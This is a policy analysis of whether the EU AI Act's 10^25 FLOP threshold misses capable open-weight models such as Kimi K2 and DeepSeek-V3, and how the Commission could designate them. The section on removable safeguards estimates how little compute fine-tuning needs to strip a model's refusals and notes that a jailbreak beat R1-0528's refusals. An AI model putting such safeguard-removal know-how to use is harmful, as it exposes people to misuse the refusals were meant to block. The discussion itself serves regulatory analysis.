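Later measurements show longer lags. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model on its hacking index, was six to seven months behind. A month earlier it had found a lag of about seven months on a test of visual reasoning about furniture assembly. CAISI estimated that V4-Pro was about eight months behind across several fields.

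The choice of test probably explains part of this spread. *How far behind are open models*, a LessWrong post by the people who run WeirdML, argues that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two compared with private ones. Developers can train toward public tests, which could explain the difference. The post also argues that private tests can overstate the gap, because testers often use outside hosting companies to keep their questions secret, and some hosts run open models in a degraded form.

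### Algorithmic progress and a fixed threshold

Algorithmic progress means better methods that let a developer reach the same capability with less compute. Examples include the mixture-of-experts design, the Muon optimiser and better data. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) calls algorithmic progress the most widely discussed structural threat to rules based on compute. *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (Hooker, 2024) cites a large body of work in which removing duplicates and poor text let developers train on less data without losing performance.

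*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) argues that such progress would soon make any fixed threshold outdated, and cites Ho and colleagues (2024). They studied language models from 2012 to 2023 and estimated that the compute needed for a given level of performance halved about every 8 months, with a likely range of 5 to 14 months. A developer's own figure gives another rate. Moonshot says it trained Kimi K3 about 2.5 times as efficiently as its predecessor, and K3 came out a year after K2. If the compute needed halves every h months, then after three years a developer needs

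10^25 / 2^(36/h) FLOP

to match what 10^25 FLOP achieved at the start.

| Rate of progress | Saving after three years | Compute that then matches 10^25 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Halving every 14 months | 6-fold | 1.7 x 10^24 |
| 2.5-fold a year, from Moonshot's claim | 16-fold | 6.4 x 10^23 |
| Halving every 8 months | 23-fold | 4.4 x 10^23 |
| Halving every 5 months | 147-fold | 6.8 x 10^22 |

The 10^25 figure dates from 2023, three years ago. At the fastest rate, matching the ability of a model trained with 10^25 FLOP in 2023 would now take less than 10^23 FLOP, the level the Commission uses as a guide to whether a model is general-purpose. The rates from Ho and colleagues are based on how well models predict text, so they leave out most of the gains from reinforcement learning and longer reasoning.

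These yearly rates explain only a little of the gap between the models compared here. V3 outscored Llama 3.1 405B five months later with about a twelfth of the compute, while a halving every 8 months would have reduced the compute needed by about a third in that time. R1's May 2025 update matched Claude 3.7 Sonnet on the ECI after three months, with an eighth of the compute. Most of such a gap reflects differences in how developers used compute at the same time, including Meta's choice of a dense design. Adjusting the threshold each year for algorithmic progress would not remove those differences.

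Efficiency gains can also justify either a lower or a higher threshold. Heim and Koessler (2024) estimate in *Training Compute Thresholds* that training compute for frontier models grows about fourfold a year, or 64-fold over three years. If every developer benefits equally from better methods, each year's new models trained on 10^25 FLOP will be more capable than the previous year's but further behind the leaders. This trend gives a regulator worried about a fixed danger, such as the ability to help with a cyberattack, a reason to lower the threshold, but it is a reason to raise it under the AI Act's test, which compares a model with the most advanced ones.

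Open-weight models haven't fallen steadily behind, partly because their developers also used more compute. DeepSeek tripled its pre-training compute in the 16 months between V3 and V4-Pro. Fine-tuning and similar steps after pre-training, which take little compute, also helped. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that these steps can improve a model as much as using 5 to 20 times more training compute would.

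### The dispute over compute as a proxy

Hooker concludes that compute thresholds are "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". Part of her argument is that policymakers never justified choosing 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP over any other figure. She also argues that researchers are poor at predicting which abilities will appear at which scale, so nobody can tell whether a threshold is in the right place.

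Her main evidence is that small models increasingly beat large ones. Llama 3 8B easily outperforms Falcon 180B, which has more than 20 times as many parameters, and between 2022 and 2024 a growing number of models with over 13 billion parameters ranked below the best smaller model on a public leaderboard. This evidence bears only indirectly on the threshold, because the leaderboard comparison uses parameters and the law counts operations. Qwen3-14B and the trillion-parameter Kimi K2, despite their difference in size, both used 3.0 x 10^24 FLOP in pre-training. The models compared above are better evidence for her point, because they differ in compute as well as size.

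Heim and Koessler accept much of this. They say that compute tracks a model's prediction error, error tracks capability and capability tracks risk, but that none of these links is perfect, and they call compute a "very crude proxy" for risk. But they argue that regulators need an easy way to choose which models to examine, and that compute suits this purpose because developers can estimate it before training, outsiders such as cloud providers can verify it, and deliberately reducing it makes a model worse. They therefore think compute should serve only as a first filter, with developers' obligations based on closer evaluation, and they criticise Hooker for neglecting its use as a filter.

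A compute threshold works as a filter only if the models that need examination are above it. Heim and Koessler acknowledged that some low-compute models could pose significant risks, and they expected the link between compute and capability to weaken gradually. V3 appeared five months after the latest data in their paper. They also recommended counting only pre-training compute, because fine-tuning usually added about 1%, and 14% in the largest case they knew of. R1's added compute is within that range, but the compute used for Kimi K3's reinforcement learning may not be.

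*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) suggests that compute may be the only tenable proxy until government agencies can evaluate AI risks well. It also argues that a false positive does little harm when a rule only requires registration or paperwork. The first argument is now weaker, at least for hacking, because the British and American institutes have since tested K3's hacking ability within a week of its launch. The second doesn't fully apply to the AI Act, which also requires providers above the threshold to reduce risks and secure their models.

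Meyers and colleagues expect training compute to matter less as the AI Office gains experience, because there are few enough providers near the frontier for the Office to examine each one. They also note that firms and officials may focus on whether a model passed the threshold instead of whether it is dangerous. DeepSeek-V4-Pro is an example, since its estimated training compute is above or below 10^25 FLOP depending on how attention is counted.

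van der Geest (2025), in *Bigger Might Not Be Better*, uses DeepSeek's success to make a broader objection, that harm depends on how people use a system. She cites the Dutch tax agency's simple risk-profiling algorithm, which wrongly flagged families for benefits fraud and led to debt collection and family separations. Heim and Koessler would agree that a compute threshold can't catch such a system. Their answer is that rules on particular uses should cover it, as the AI Act's rules on high-risk systems do, so the Dutch case does little to show that 10^25 is the wrong test for general-purpose models.

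Run-time compute, which the threshold doesn't count, can replace training compute only up to a point. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) describes run-time compute as a serious threat to compute thresholds, but notes that a GPT-4-level model given 100,000 times as much might be unable to use most of the extra, because performance plateaus and getting past each plateau takes research.

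### How many models will pass the threshold

*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts how many models will exceed each level of training compute. It assumes that the total compute used for AI grows about 4.1-fold a year, with 40% going to training released models in 2025 and 2026 and 30% after that. It divides this training compute among models of different sizes in the proportions seen from 2017 to 2023, and repeats the calculation 1,000 times with varied assumptions. The table shows the median cumulative count, with the 90% range in brackets.

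| End of year | Above 10^25 FLOP | Above 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 45 (32 to 64) | 7 (3 to 11) |
| 2026 | 77 (51 to 119) | 24 (12 to 38) |
| 2027 | 117 (76 to 201) | 47 (27 to 81) |
| 2028 | 165 (103 to 306) | 81 (45 to 148) |

All the actual counts from 2020 to 2023 fall within the forecast's ranges, but Kumar and Manning had fitted the forecast to data from those years. Its estimate of 23 models above 10^25 FLOP at the end of 2024 is better evidence of its accuracy, since Epoch AI had counted 24 by then, although Kumar and Manning had set the size of that year's largest model by hand.

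The number of models the Act covers could be lower than forecast, because companies may never offer some models in the EU and image or video generators might not qualify as general-purpose. It could also be higher, because the forecast uses a database of notable models, which omits some models, and leaves out companies that modify existing models heavily enough to become providers themselves.

Heim and Koessler estimated that renting the chips for 10^25 operations cost about $7 million in 2024. Hardware price-performance doubles roughly every two years, so the same run would cost about $2.6 million three years later. The threshold would then no longer single out rich companies unless it were raised.

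If the forecast is right, most models over the threshold in 2028 will be far from the frontier, since the median forecast has only 27 above 10^27 FLOP. Kumar and Manning also counted models within a factor of ten of the largest training run to date, and that number stays at about 14 to 16 a year. A threshold set this way, relative to the largest run, would reduce false positives but add false negatives. After Grok 4 it would have been 5 x 10^25 FLOP, five times the present threshold, and every open-weight model in the ECI table would have been even further below it.

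### Whether the misses are systematic

Between December 2024 and January 2026, the threshold systematically missed capable models. V3, R1, Qwen3, K2 and K2.5 were all close to the leading models but well below 10^25 FLOP. The same was true of the GLM models and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, so the pattern is not confined to China. The misses recurred partly because the developers covered here used mixture-of-experts designs, added reasoning with little extra compute and, in several cases, trained on text from other models, whose training compute the Commission does not count.

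The strongest open-weight models of 2026 have not followed this pattern. V4-Pro is at the threshold and Kimi K3 is probably above it, although the law did not change. No model below the threshold has led the whole field in these data. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, written when GPT-4 was a current model, argued that frontier language models had consistently been the ones trained with the most compute. That claim needs only a small correction for 2025, when GPT-5 led Grok 4 with an estimated seventh of its compute. The threshold has repeatedly missed models a few months behind the leaders, and cheaper models such as V4-Flash may continue to fall into this group.

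Defenders of the threshold can answer that the law is meant to exclude these models. Article 3(64) requires capabilities that "match or exceed" those of the most advanced models, and a model that trails by four months does not meet that standard. On that reading, the threshold correctly excluded V3, Qwen3 and K2 without anyone running an evaluation.

This is a strong reply for hacking, where every measurement shows a clear gap, but the same standard would also remove many models above the threshold. Qwen3-Max and Claude 3.7 Sonnet were also behind GPT-5 by September 2025. Their providers would have to prove it, while the developer of an equally capable model below the threshold would have to do nothing. The measurements are also too coarse to settle close cases. Epoch AI's central estimate for GPT-5.5, released three days after K2.6, is 158.2, which falls within its range for K2.6 of 148.4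 to 159.3.

R1 is the hardest case for this defence because it matched o1 in mathematics and programming only weeks after o1's full release. R1 would still fail a test that required parity in every skill, because its factual recall is weaker, but so would most models of any size.

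## What the Commission would have to show to designate one of these models

The Commission may be able to designate a model without proving parity in every skill. Point (b) of Article 51(1) covers a model with "capabilities or an impact equivalent" to those in point (a), judged by the criteria in Annex XIII, and training compute is only one of those criteria. The Commission bears the burden of proof, whereas above 10^25 FLOP the provider does. Kimi K2 is a useful test case because some of the criteria support designation and others weigh against it.

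### Equivalent to what

Article 51 of the EU AI Act does not specify how capable a model has to be for the Commission to designate it. If "equivalent" means the high-impact level in point (a), K2 has to be roughly as capable as the leading models.

The Act's preamble suggests a lower bar. Under *Recital 111*, designation complements the compute threshold and is for models equivalent to those "captured by the set threshold", many of which are no longer near the frontier. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, K2 Thinking scores higher than three models above 10^25 FLOP (Qwen3-Max, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4) but lower than Grok 4 and GPT-5. It would easily meet the recital's standard but could well fail the stricter comparison with frontier models.

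EU courts use recitals to interpret unclear provisions, but not to override clear ones. "Equivalent" is unclear enough for the recital to matter. Moonshot could reply that providers can rebut the 10^25 presumption, so not every model above the threshold belongs in the stricter class. It could also argue that beating GPT-4 proves very little. The Commission would have a safer case if it compared K2 with recent models above the threshold.

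The phrase "capabilities or an impact" suggests that a very widely used model could qualify without frontier capabilities, and two of the Annex XIII criteria measure use rather than capability. But Article 3(65) limits systemic risk to models with high-impact capabilities. A court would have to either ignore "or an impact" or accept that a model can be designated as having systemic risk when it poses none under the Act's own definition. Courts usually avoid readings that leave words without effect, which favours the Commission. Still, a decision based on wide use alone would be easier to challenge than one that also relied on capability.

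### Annex XIII applied to Kimi K2

*Criteria for the Designation of General-Purpose AI models with Systemic Risk*, the annex as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, lists seven criteria that the Commission "shall take into account". The Commission must consider all seven, but Recital 111 calls for an overall assessment, so K2 doesn't have to meet every one.

| Criterion | Evidence on K2 | Who holds the evidence | Favours designation? |
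|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Number of parameters | Just over 1 trillion stored, 32.6 billion active | Anyone with the files | Yes on stored parameters, no on active ones |
| (b) Quality or size of the data | 15.5 trillion tokens | Moonshot | Hardly |
| (c) Training compute | About 3.0 x 10^24 FLOP | Moonshot, for the token count | No |
| (d) Input and output modalities | Text only | Anyone | Neutral |
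| (e) Benchmarks, autonomy, tools | Strong at agentic tasks, weaker at hacking | Anyone who runs tests | Yes, at release |
| (f) Reach in the EU market | No public figure | Moonshot and hosting companies | Unknown |
| (g) Registered end-users | No public figure | Moonshot | Unknown |

**Parameters.** The Commission could easily prove how many parameters a model has, but the number is hard to interpret because the annex doesn't set a threshold for a large model or specify whether to count stored or active parameters. Two passages outside the annex support counting stored parameters. Recital 98 treats a billion parameters as a sign of generality, and the Commission's compute formula uses the total number, though only for dense models. Moonshot could answer that stored parameters are a poor guide to a mixture-of-experts model.

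**Data.** The size of the data set doesn't distinguish K2. Alibaba trained even its 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on 36 trillion tokens, more than twice as many as Moonshot used for K2. Quality might distinguish K2, since Moonshot had a model rephrase some of the text to make it more useful, but the annex has no measure of quality and Moonshot hasn't published the data. The training-content summary that every provider must publish will describe the sources but not their quality.

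The compute criterion is the main obstacle. Better Regulation's *Criteria for the designation of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk* shows that the annex also allows the Commission to use the estimated cost, duration or energy use of training as indicators of compute, but these would not make K2 look bigger. If Moonshot's chips did as much work per hour as DeepSeek's, K2 took about 2.5 million chip-hours, which comes to $5 million at $2 an hour, or 1.8 gigawatt-hours at 700 watts per chip. A training run at the threshold would take about three times the chip-hours, money and energy.

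Low compute alone can't rule out designation, because the Act provides for designation as a complement to the threshold. The Commission would have to explain why K2's other features outweigh its low compute.

**Modalities.** K2 reads and writes text, like most models in the stricter class. K2.5 also processes images, which slightly strengthens the case for designating it. The annex mentions "state of the art thresholds" for high-impact capabilities in each modality, but the Commission had set none when it issued the Guidelines.

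The Commission's best argument rests on the benchmarks and autonomy criterion, which covers how many tasks a model can do without further training, how well it adapts to new ones, how autonomous and scalable it is, and what tools it can use. The Commission says in an FAQ that autonomy or tool use "can be decisive" in a designation, and Moonshot trained K2 to work autonomously and use tools.

Open weights strengthen the case under this criterion in one respect, because anyone who downloads K2 can give it a web browser, a command line or a company's internal systems, and can fine-tune it for a new task. When a company offers its model only as a service, it decides which tools to connect, so "the tools it has access to" is a definite list. The Commission could reasonably assess K2 with the tools a capable user would add.

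The benchmark evidence is more mixed. K2 was near the frontier on agentic tasks at release, but K2 Thinking was far behind on hacking. The Commission would also have to choose a date for the comparison. When a provider contests its classification, the Commission compares the model with others "at the time of notification", and the equivalent date for a designation is presumably the date of the decision. K2 is now more than a year old and would look much weaker against the leading models of October 2026 than it did at release.

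The Commission could avoid some of this problem by using results for K2.6. It treats a provider's later development of a model as part of the same lifecycle, so those results can count as evidence about the model Moonshot first released in July 2025. But K2.6 already trailed GPT-5.5 by about seven points on the Epoch index when both came out in April 2026.

The annex presumes that a model's reach gives it a high impact on the EU market once at least 10,000 registered business users established in the Union have access to it. The Digital Markets Act, the EU's law on large online platforms, has a similar test of 10,000 active business users a year. Counting users this way suits platforms, where every business has an account, but a company can download K2 from Hugging Face without registering with Moonshot. Download counts also include repeat and automated downloads, and don't show which ones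 came from European businesses.

Other businesses use K2 through hosting companies, and the annex doesn't specify with whom a user must be registered. The presumption covers a model "made available to" enough business users, which could mean that a host only has to offer it. A cloud company with 10,000 European business customers would then trigger the presumption on the day it added K2 to its catalogue, even if nobody used it. The same would happen with Qwen3-8B or any other small open model, so a court would probably want evidence of use. The Commission would then have to collect usage figures from every large host and count each business only once.

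The Commission can also try to prove reach without the presumption. Röttger, Hovy and colleagues (2025) proposed a method for measuring reach in *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk*, a study for the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's science service. They focus on risks that come from wide use, such as the same bias affecting many people at once. The study doesn't necessarily reflect the Commission's position. K2 Thinking is a weak candidate, at least on downloads, where it trailed far behind R1.

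To assess the number of registered end-users, the Commission can ask Moonshot how many people in the EU have accounts with its service. Those accounts cover the whole service, so they don't show who used K2 and who used a successor. They also don't count people who run the downloaded weights. The annex sets no threshold for this criterion, so the Commission would need to compare even a complete count with those of other models.

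A designation of K2 would therefore have to rest mainly on its capabilities, with its size as supporting evidence. For a closed model with the same capabilities, the Commission could also cite customer numbers from a single company.

### How a designation would proceed

The Commission can act on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from the scientific panel, which has 60 independent experts according to the European Commission. An alert requires a simple majority of the panel's members, or 31 of 60, under the rule reproduced in Springlex's *Article 18 Procedure to issue qualified alerts* (2025).

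Article 90 of the AI Act lets the scientific panel issue an alert if it suspects that a model poses a "concrete identifiable risk at Union level" or meets the conditions in Article 51. Article 52(4), which covers designation, refers only to alerts about a concrete risk. An alert arguing only that K2 is as capable as the leading models would not fit that wording, though the Commission could take up the same evidence on its own initiative. The panel also has to identify a contact at the provider, which could take some effort for a company in Beijing that relies on the open-source exemption and has no EU representative.

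After an alert, the Commission "may" use its powers to assess the matter, but it isn't obliged to. It must first inform the AI Board, which is made up of representatives of the member states.

On the Commission's reading of the AI Act, it would have to use Article 52(4) and Annex XIII to designate K2. The last sentence of Article 52(1) looks like a shorter route, because it lets the Commission designate a model "presenting systemic risks" that nobody has told it about, and doesn't mention the annex. But the Guidelines tie this power to providers that broke their duty to notify, and the Commission sees no such duty below 10^25 FLOP. It could use Article 52(1) against DeepSeek or Moonshot if V4-Pro or K3 turned out to be above the threshold and the developer had not notified it.

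The start date of the stricter duties also depends on the route. After a designation under Article 52(4), they begin only when the Commission informs the provider, but if the provider failed to notify the Commission, they are backdated.

The Commission can still designate a model under Annex XIII after its provider has persuaded the Commission that it lacks high-impact capabilities. If DeepSeek notified V4-Pro and succeeded with that argument, for example, it would remain open to later designation and would have to notify again if the facts behind the decision changed substantially.

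A designated provider can ask for a reassessment six months after the designation at the earliest, and again six months after any decision to keep it. The request must give "objective, detailed and new reasons" that have arisen since the designation. The Commission must consider the request but doesn't have to reassess. Newer models by other developers would be an obvious reason. GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 came out eight months apart, and the leading score on the Epoch index rose by about eight points in that time. An open-weight model that barely qualified could fall clearly behind the leaders before its provider was allowed to ask. The provider could also challenge the original decision in the EU courts.

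### The power to test a model

*Article 92* of the EU AI Act lets the AI Office run its own evaluations for two purposes. It can check whether a provider complies with its obligations, when the information the Office has requested is insufficient, and it can investigate the systemic risks of "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". On its face, the second purpose excludes a model that has not yet been put in that class, so the Office could not use it to find out whether an unclassified model below the threshold belongs there.

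The Office could try to get around this by arguing that it has to measure K2's capabilities to check whether Moonshot is complying with the stricter duties. Those duties apply to providers of models with high-impact capabilities, regardless of training compute. Moonshot would answer that the Office has no grounds to suspect a breach until it shows that the duties apply.

For K2, the dispute hardly matters, because the Office can download the weights and test them without asking the provider. It matters more for closed models, where the provider controls access. Open weights make it easier to show that a model meets the capability criterion in Annex XIII, but harder to show that it meets the user-based criteria.

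Once the Office has a legal basis, it can get much more access than it would by downloading the model. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755*, adopted on 20 July 2026, lets the Commission request the weights, the source code, the hosting infrastructure and as much access as the provider's own employees have. The Commission can also make the provider switch off logging so that it can't see what the evaluators are testing. It can appoint outside experts, but must check whether they have had contracts with AI providers over at least the previous 12 months.

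For an open-weight model, it would also be useful to test the provider's hosted version, with its tools and the software that coordinates several copies. Moonshot's K2.5 did much better on a web-research test as a group of agents than alone, so testing only the downloaded model would understate what Moonshot's customers can do. The Commission can also request information from the provider, such as training records and user numbers.

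The same regulation lets the Commission keep a model off the market as an urgent interim measure, before opening formal proceedings. The Commission needs preliminary evidence that the provider has infringed the Act, and there must be a risk of serious damage. A provider below the threshold has few duties under the Act that it could breach, and an order could not recover copies of K2 that people have already downloaded.

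### The argument for designating ESM3

The most detailed published argument for designating a model below the threshold is *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues, 2026). ESM3 is a family of models that design proteins. A user supplies part of a protein's sequence, structure or function, and the model fills in the rest. The family has versions with 1.4 billion, 7 billion and 98 billion parameters, and researchers can download the smallest.

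Qureshi and colleagues divide a biological attack into seven steps, from forming the intention to releasing the agent. They judge that ESM3 could make four of them easier: designing the agent, learning from tests, building it and turning it into a weapon. They based these subjective ratings on ESM3's documentation, not on experiments. They also cite researchers who doubt that such tools add much real-world risk.

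The main legal obstacle to designating ESM3 is that only general-purpose models can enter the stricter class, and ESM3 may not be one. The Commission's rule of thumb requires a model to generate language, or images or video from text, and ESM3 does none of these. The Commission also gives a model trained specifically to simulate physical systems as an example of one outside the rules. Qureshi and colleagues answer that the Act doesn't define "significant generality". ESM3 has more than the billion parameters that Recital 98 associates with it, and can do many tasks within biology. Annex XIII also names "biological sequences" as a type of input and output to consider, which is good evidence that lawmakers had such models in mind.

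One proposal is for the Commission to read the definition of a general-purpose AI model broadly and then designate ESM3 under Article 51(1)(b). Its proponents call this the easiest short-term remedy, but would prefer to combine it with a change to the Guidelines, either dropping the language requirement or adding a test for generality within one field. Their other options are to amend the Act so that Annex XIII applies to models that aren't general-purpose, and to use export controls and biosecurity law.

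One number in the paper looks wrong in a way that affects the argument. It gives 1.07 x 10^24 FLOP for the training of the smallest version, on 771 billion tokens, and concludes that even this version exceeds the 10^23 guide for general-purpose models tenfold. The shortcut gives

6 x (1.4 x 10^9) x (7.71 x 10^11) ≈ 6.5 x 10^21 FLOP,

less than a tenth of that guide. The developer would have had to repeat the whole data set about 165 times to reach the paper's figure. The 98-billion-parameter version comes to 4.5 x 10^23 FLOP for one pass, so the figure probably belongs to that model. The version anyone can download may therefore fail the Commission's compute guide as well as its language test. The Commission says that exceptional models can be general-purpose without meeting its criteria, but it would have to make that case from scratch.

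K2 has none of these difficulties, since it is plainly general-purpose, but ESM3 has a better claim to lead its field. The ESM3 paper presents the model as state of the art in protein design, while K2 was at best among the leaders. ESM3 isn't equivalent to the most advanced general-purpose models across all tasks, because it can't write ordinary text. However, Annex XIII's reference to thresholds "for each modality" supports a narrower comparison. If the Commission accepted that for proteins, it would be easier to argue that K2 could qualify on agentic work alone, without matching GPT-5 at science or factual recall.

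### August 2027 and the later versions

Article 111(3) of the Act sets the August 2027 deadline for models that were on the market before 2 August 2025. The Commission treats a model as placed on the market when it is first uploaded to a public site where people in the EU can download it, so a Chinese developer doesn't need an EU sales office to qualify for the extra time. K2 met the cut-off by a few weeks.

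| Model | First release | Later versions | When its duties apply |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | R1, R1-0528, V3.1, V3.2 | August 2027 |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | Spring 2025 | July 2025 update | August 2027 |
| Kimi K2 | July 2025 | K2 Thinking | August 2027 |
| Kimi K2.5 and K2.6 | January and April 2026 | | August 2027 if they are stages of K2, otherwise from release |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | April 2026 | V4-Pro-0813 | From release |
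| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | | From release |

Later versions keep the original model's date under the Commission's lifecycle rule, but it is unclear whether this applies to K2.5. The Commission says a lifecycle begins with "the large pre-training run", which it describes as the foundational run on a large amount of data that builds general capabilities. K2.5 started from K2's weights, so it looks like further development of the same model. But Moonshot apparently trained it on another 15 trillion tokens, almost as many as in K2's original run, which looks like a second foundational run.

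The Commission treats anyone who modifies another provider's model as the provider of a new model if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For K2, that threshold is about 10^24 FLOP, and K2.5's extra training used nearly three times as much. A competitor that had done the same training on K2 in January 2026 would have had to comply at once, while Moonshot may have until August 2027.

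Under the rule for modifiers, if the Commission designated K2, it would also presume that any version modified with more than a third of K2's training compute had high-impact capabilities. Ordinary fine-tuning uses far less, so most existing adaptations of K2 would not be covered.

Designating one of the older models now may have little immediate effect. The Commission has been able to designate models since August 2025, a year before it could impose fines. It says in the Guidelines that a designated provider must comply from the moment it learns of the decision, but also that older models have until August 2027 to meet all their obligations. It doesn't explain how to reconcile these statements. The Act's wording supports the later date, since Article 111(3) makes no exception for designated models. If so, designating K2 today would create no enforceable duties for about ten months, by which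 time the model would be two years old. A designation of V4-Pro would take effect immediately.

### The Commission's record since January 2025

The Commission said in January 2025, the month DeepSeek released R1, that it was monitoring the company. It has also acknowledged that developers can reach frontier capability with less compute than before. Neither statement led to a change in the 10^25 figure.

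The Commission's preparatory work has focused on measurement. In October 2025 the Joint Research Centre (2025) announced a set of studies by outside researchers on compute, generality, capability, behaviour, reach and risk, and said it expected them to inform policy under the Act. Besides the work on reach, the set includes *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models* (Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren, 2025), which addresses the question that would decide a designation of K2. The Commission hasn't adopted either proposal. It has also invited bids for technical help with AI safety, including tests of AI agents, which are directly relevant to the autonomy criterion.

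In February 2026 the Commission reportedly postponed more detailed criteria for designation. It can still designate models under Annex XIII, but without those criteria it would have to defend its choice of benchmarks and comparison models for the first time in an individual case. Providers below the threshold also have no official way to predict whether their models might be designated.

The Commission's enforcement powers took effect in August. It reportedly sent requests for information on 29 August and was testing Chinese open-weight models by October. The requests could fill gaps in the evidence on compute and users, and the tests could provide evidence on capability. Neither step designates a model or shows that the Commission intends to designate one.

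No reliable source shows that the Commission has designated any model. According to one unsigned website, it did so in May 2026, but no official document confirms this. The Act requires the Commission to publish a list of systemic-risk models, subject to trade secrets, and the Commission's page on Article 52 links to the Guidelines but not to a list. This is weak evidence that no model has been designated, since the list could be elsewhere on the site and would also include models that entered the class by exceeding the threshold.

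## Whether to designate, and what other triggers would catch

The Commission can probably designate models such as Kimi K2, but a designation is worth the effort only if it changes what somebody does. A decision can still affect a release if it reaches the developer before the weights are published. Moonshot published K2's weights in July 2025 and can't take them back.

### What designation could change

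The AI Act defines the stricter class by capability, so designation can correct mismatches between a model's capability and its training compute. For example, Alibaba's Qwen3-Max and Qwen3-235B-A22B are about equally capable, but only Qwen3-Max is over the threshold.

Both models trail the leaders, so it would be consistent for the Commission either to designate the smaller one or to release Qwen3-Max from the class. Leaving both classifications unchanged is harder to defend.

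A better reason to act is that an open-weight release can't be undone. If a company finds that its hosted model helps with cyberattacks, it can add a filter for every user the next day. *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), on the website artificialintelligenceact.eu, lists model recalls among the Commission's enforcement powers, but a recall of open weights would remove them only from the official download page and perhaps some hosts.

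This is also the main argument against designating models that have already been released, because little can still be mitigated. It applies more strongly to some of the four duties in Article 55 than to others.

| Duty | K2's published weights | Moonshot's hosted service and later versions |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluate the model | Still useful to hosts and businesses that run it | Useful |
| Assess and mitigate risks | Almost nothing left to change | Filters, monitoring, changes before the next release |
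| Report serious incidents | Only those that outsiders notice | Those visible in the company's own logs |
| Protect the model from theft | Pointless | Matters for unreleased versions |

Designating an old open model would therefore matter mostly through its effect on successors. The benefit would be real for a line that is still growing, as K2's was until at least April 2026, but small for V3 or the original Qwen3.

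Incident reporting doesn't have to depend on classification. Meyers and colleagues point out that providers outside the stricter class have no duty to monitor their models after release or to report serious incidents. They want every company in the supply chain to share such information, especially the cloud and model platforms that host many models. For open-weight models, this would probably produce more reports than designating the developer, since hosts can see misuse that the developer can't.

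### Safeguards that users can remove

Companies usually protect a hosted model with software on their servers that screens requests and answers, and with post-training that teaches the model to refuse some requests. The screening software doesn't come with the weights, as 刘 (2026) explains in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, a report for the Chinese business news service Yicai. The trained refusals do, but anyone who can fine-tune the model can train it to stop refusing.

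Undoing a model's refusals by fine-tuning takes very little compute. If a thousand examples of 1,000 tokens each were enough to undo V3's refusals, training on them once would take about 2.5 x 10^17 FLOP. One H100 at 50% utilisation performs that many operations in under ten minutes, though V3 needs many chips to hold it in memory. Attackers may not need to fine-tune at all, since a common jailbreak got past R1-0528's refusals in CAISI's tests.

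Developers can instead leave out the dangerous ability, for example by removing offensive hacking material from the training data. Xiaojian Li, founder of the safety company Fangcun AI, considers this a good but incomplete compromise between cost and effectiveness, according to a report by Ding and Anderson that Business Standard carried in late 2026. An attacker would then have to teach the model the missing skills, which takes more data and expertise than undoing a refusal. This too has to happen before release.

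There is some evidence of harm from released models. Ding and Anderson also report that, according to the security company CrowdStrike, hackers used DeepSeek's model in attacks on organisations in 14 countries. They don't identify the version, and this doesn't show that the attacks would have failed with another model. The finding supports closer scrutiny of DeepSeek more than it supports any particular legal classification, because harm alone doesn't meet the Act's definition of systemic risk.

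### Objections from developers and lawyers

Because the detailed criteria are late, the Commission might choose the benchmarks for its first designation after the fact, which would give the developer good reason to complain. Publishing the benchmarks first would answer most of that complaint. But the developer faces uncertainty even without a designation, since a capable enough model falls under the stricter duties automatically. A designation would at least give the developer a date, reasons and a decision it could appeal.

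Cost is a more serious matter for open developers, who lose three paperwork exemptions and take on the four duties. Most companies would probably comply by following the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to the Act. According to an encyclopaedia article of the same name, the code requires independent outsiders to evaluate each model unless the provider can't find a qualified evaluator or can show that its model is "similarly safe" to one that already complies.

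Showing that two models are similarly safe requires knowing their architectures as well as their scores, and outsiders usually know both only for open-weight models. Once one open model had passed, other developers could perhaps use it as their reference. The first developer would still pay the full cost unless governments bore some of it, as the British and American institutes did when they tested Kimi K3's hacking skills.

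*How to Comply With the EU's AI Act*, a commentary from the education company DeepLearning.AI, rejects the idea of systemic risk and calls for lighter burdens, especially on open-source projects. It compares limiting a model's inherent risk to limiting that of an electric motor, which would only make the motor useless. The comparison works for most uses of a language model, where an organization such as a bank or hospital is responsible for what it builds with the model. But it works badly for hacking, because rules on using a model don't restrain someone who intends to break the law.

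### How much leverage the EU has

For a provider with global turnover below €500 million, the maximum fine is €15 million. A well-funded developer in Beijing or Hangzhou with few European customers could pay the fine rather than comply, or ignore it. It is also unclear whether an order restricting K2's access to the EU market would bind a European cloud company that runs its own copy.

The AI Office has more leverage over developers that sell a service in Europe. The Digital Omnibus made it the sole supervisor of certain AI systems built on general-purpose models. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the Office can impose periodic penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover for continuing infringements. These powers may cover a developer's chatbot, but they do not cover model weights posted on Hugging Face.

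Chinese open models can have influence abroad even if their developers have no offices or customers there. Homeland Security Newswire's *Open Models Are Becoming a Tool of Chinese Statecraft* reports that Rakuten AI 3.0, Japan's largest model at its launch in March 2026, turned out to be built on DeepSeek-V3. Another model with Japanese government funding and Singapore's Sea-Lion are built on Qwen. The EU therefore has reason to find out what such models can do, but sanctioning the original developer would have little effect on the models built on its work.

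### A handful of providers

The Commission has presented the code's safety chapter as relevant only to the few providers of the most advanced models. On that basis, some argue that designating models a few months behind the leaders would extend the class beyond its purpose.

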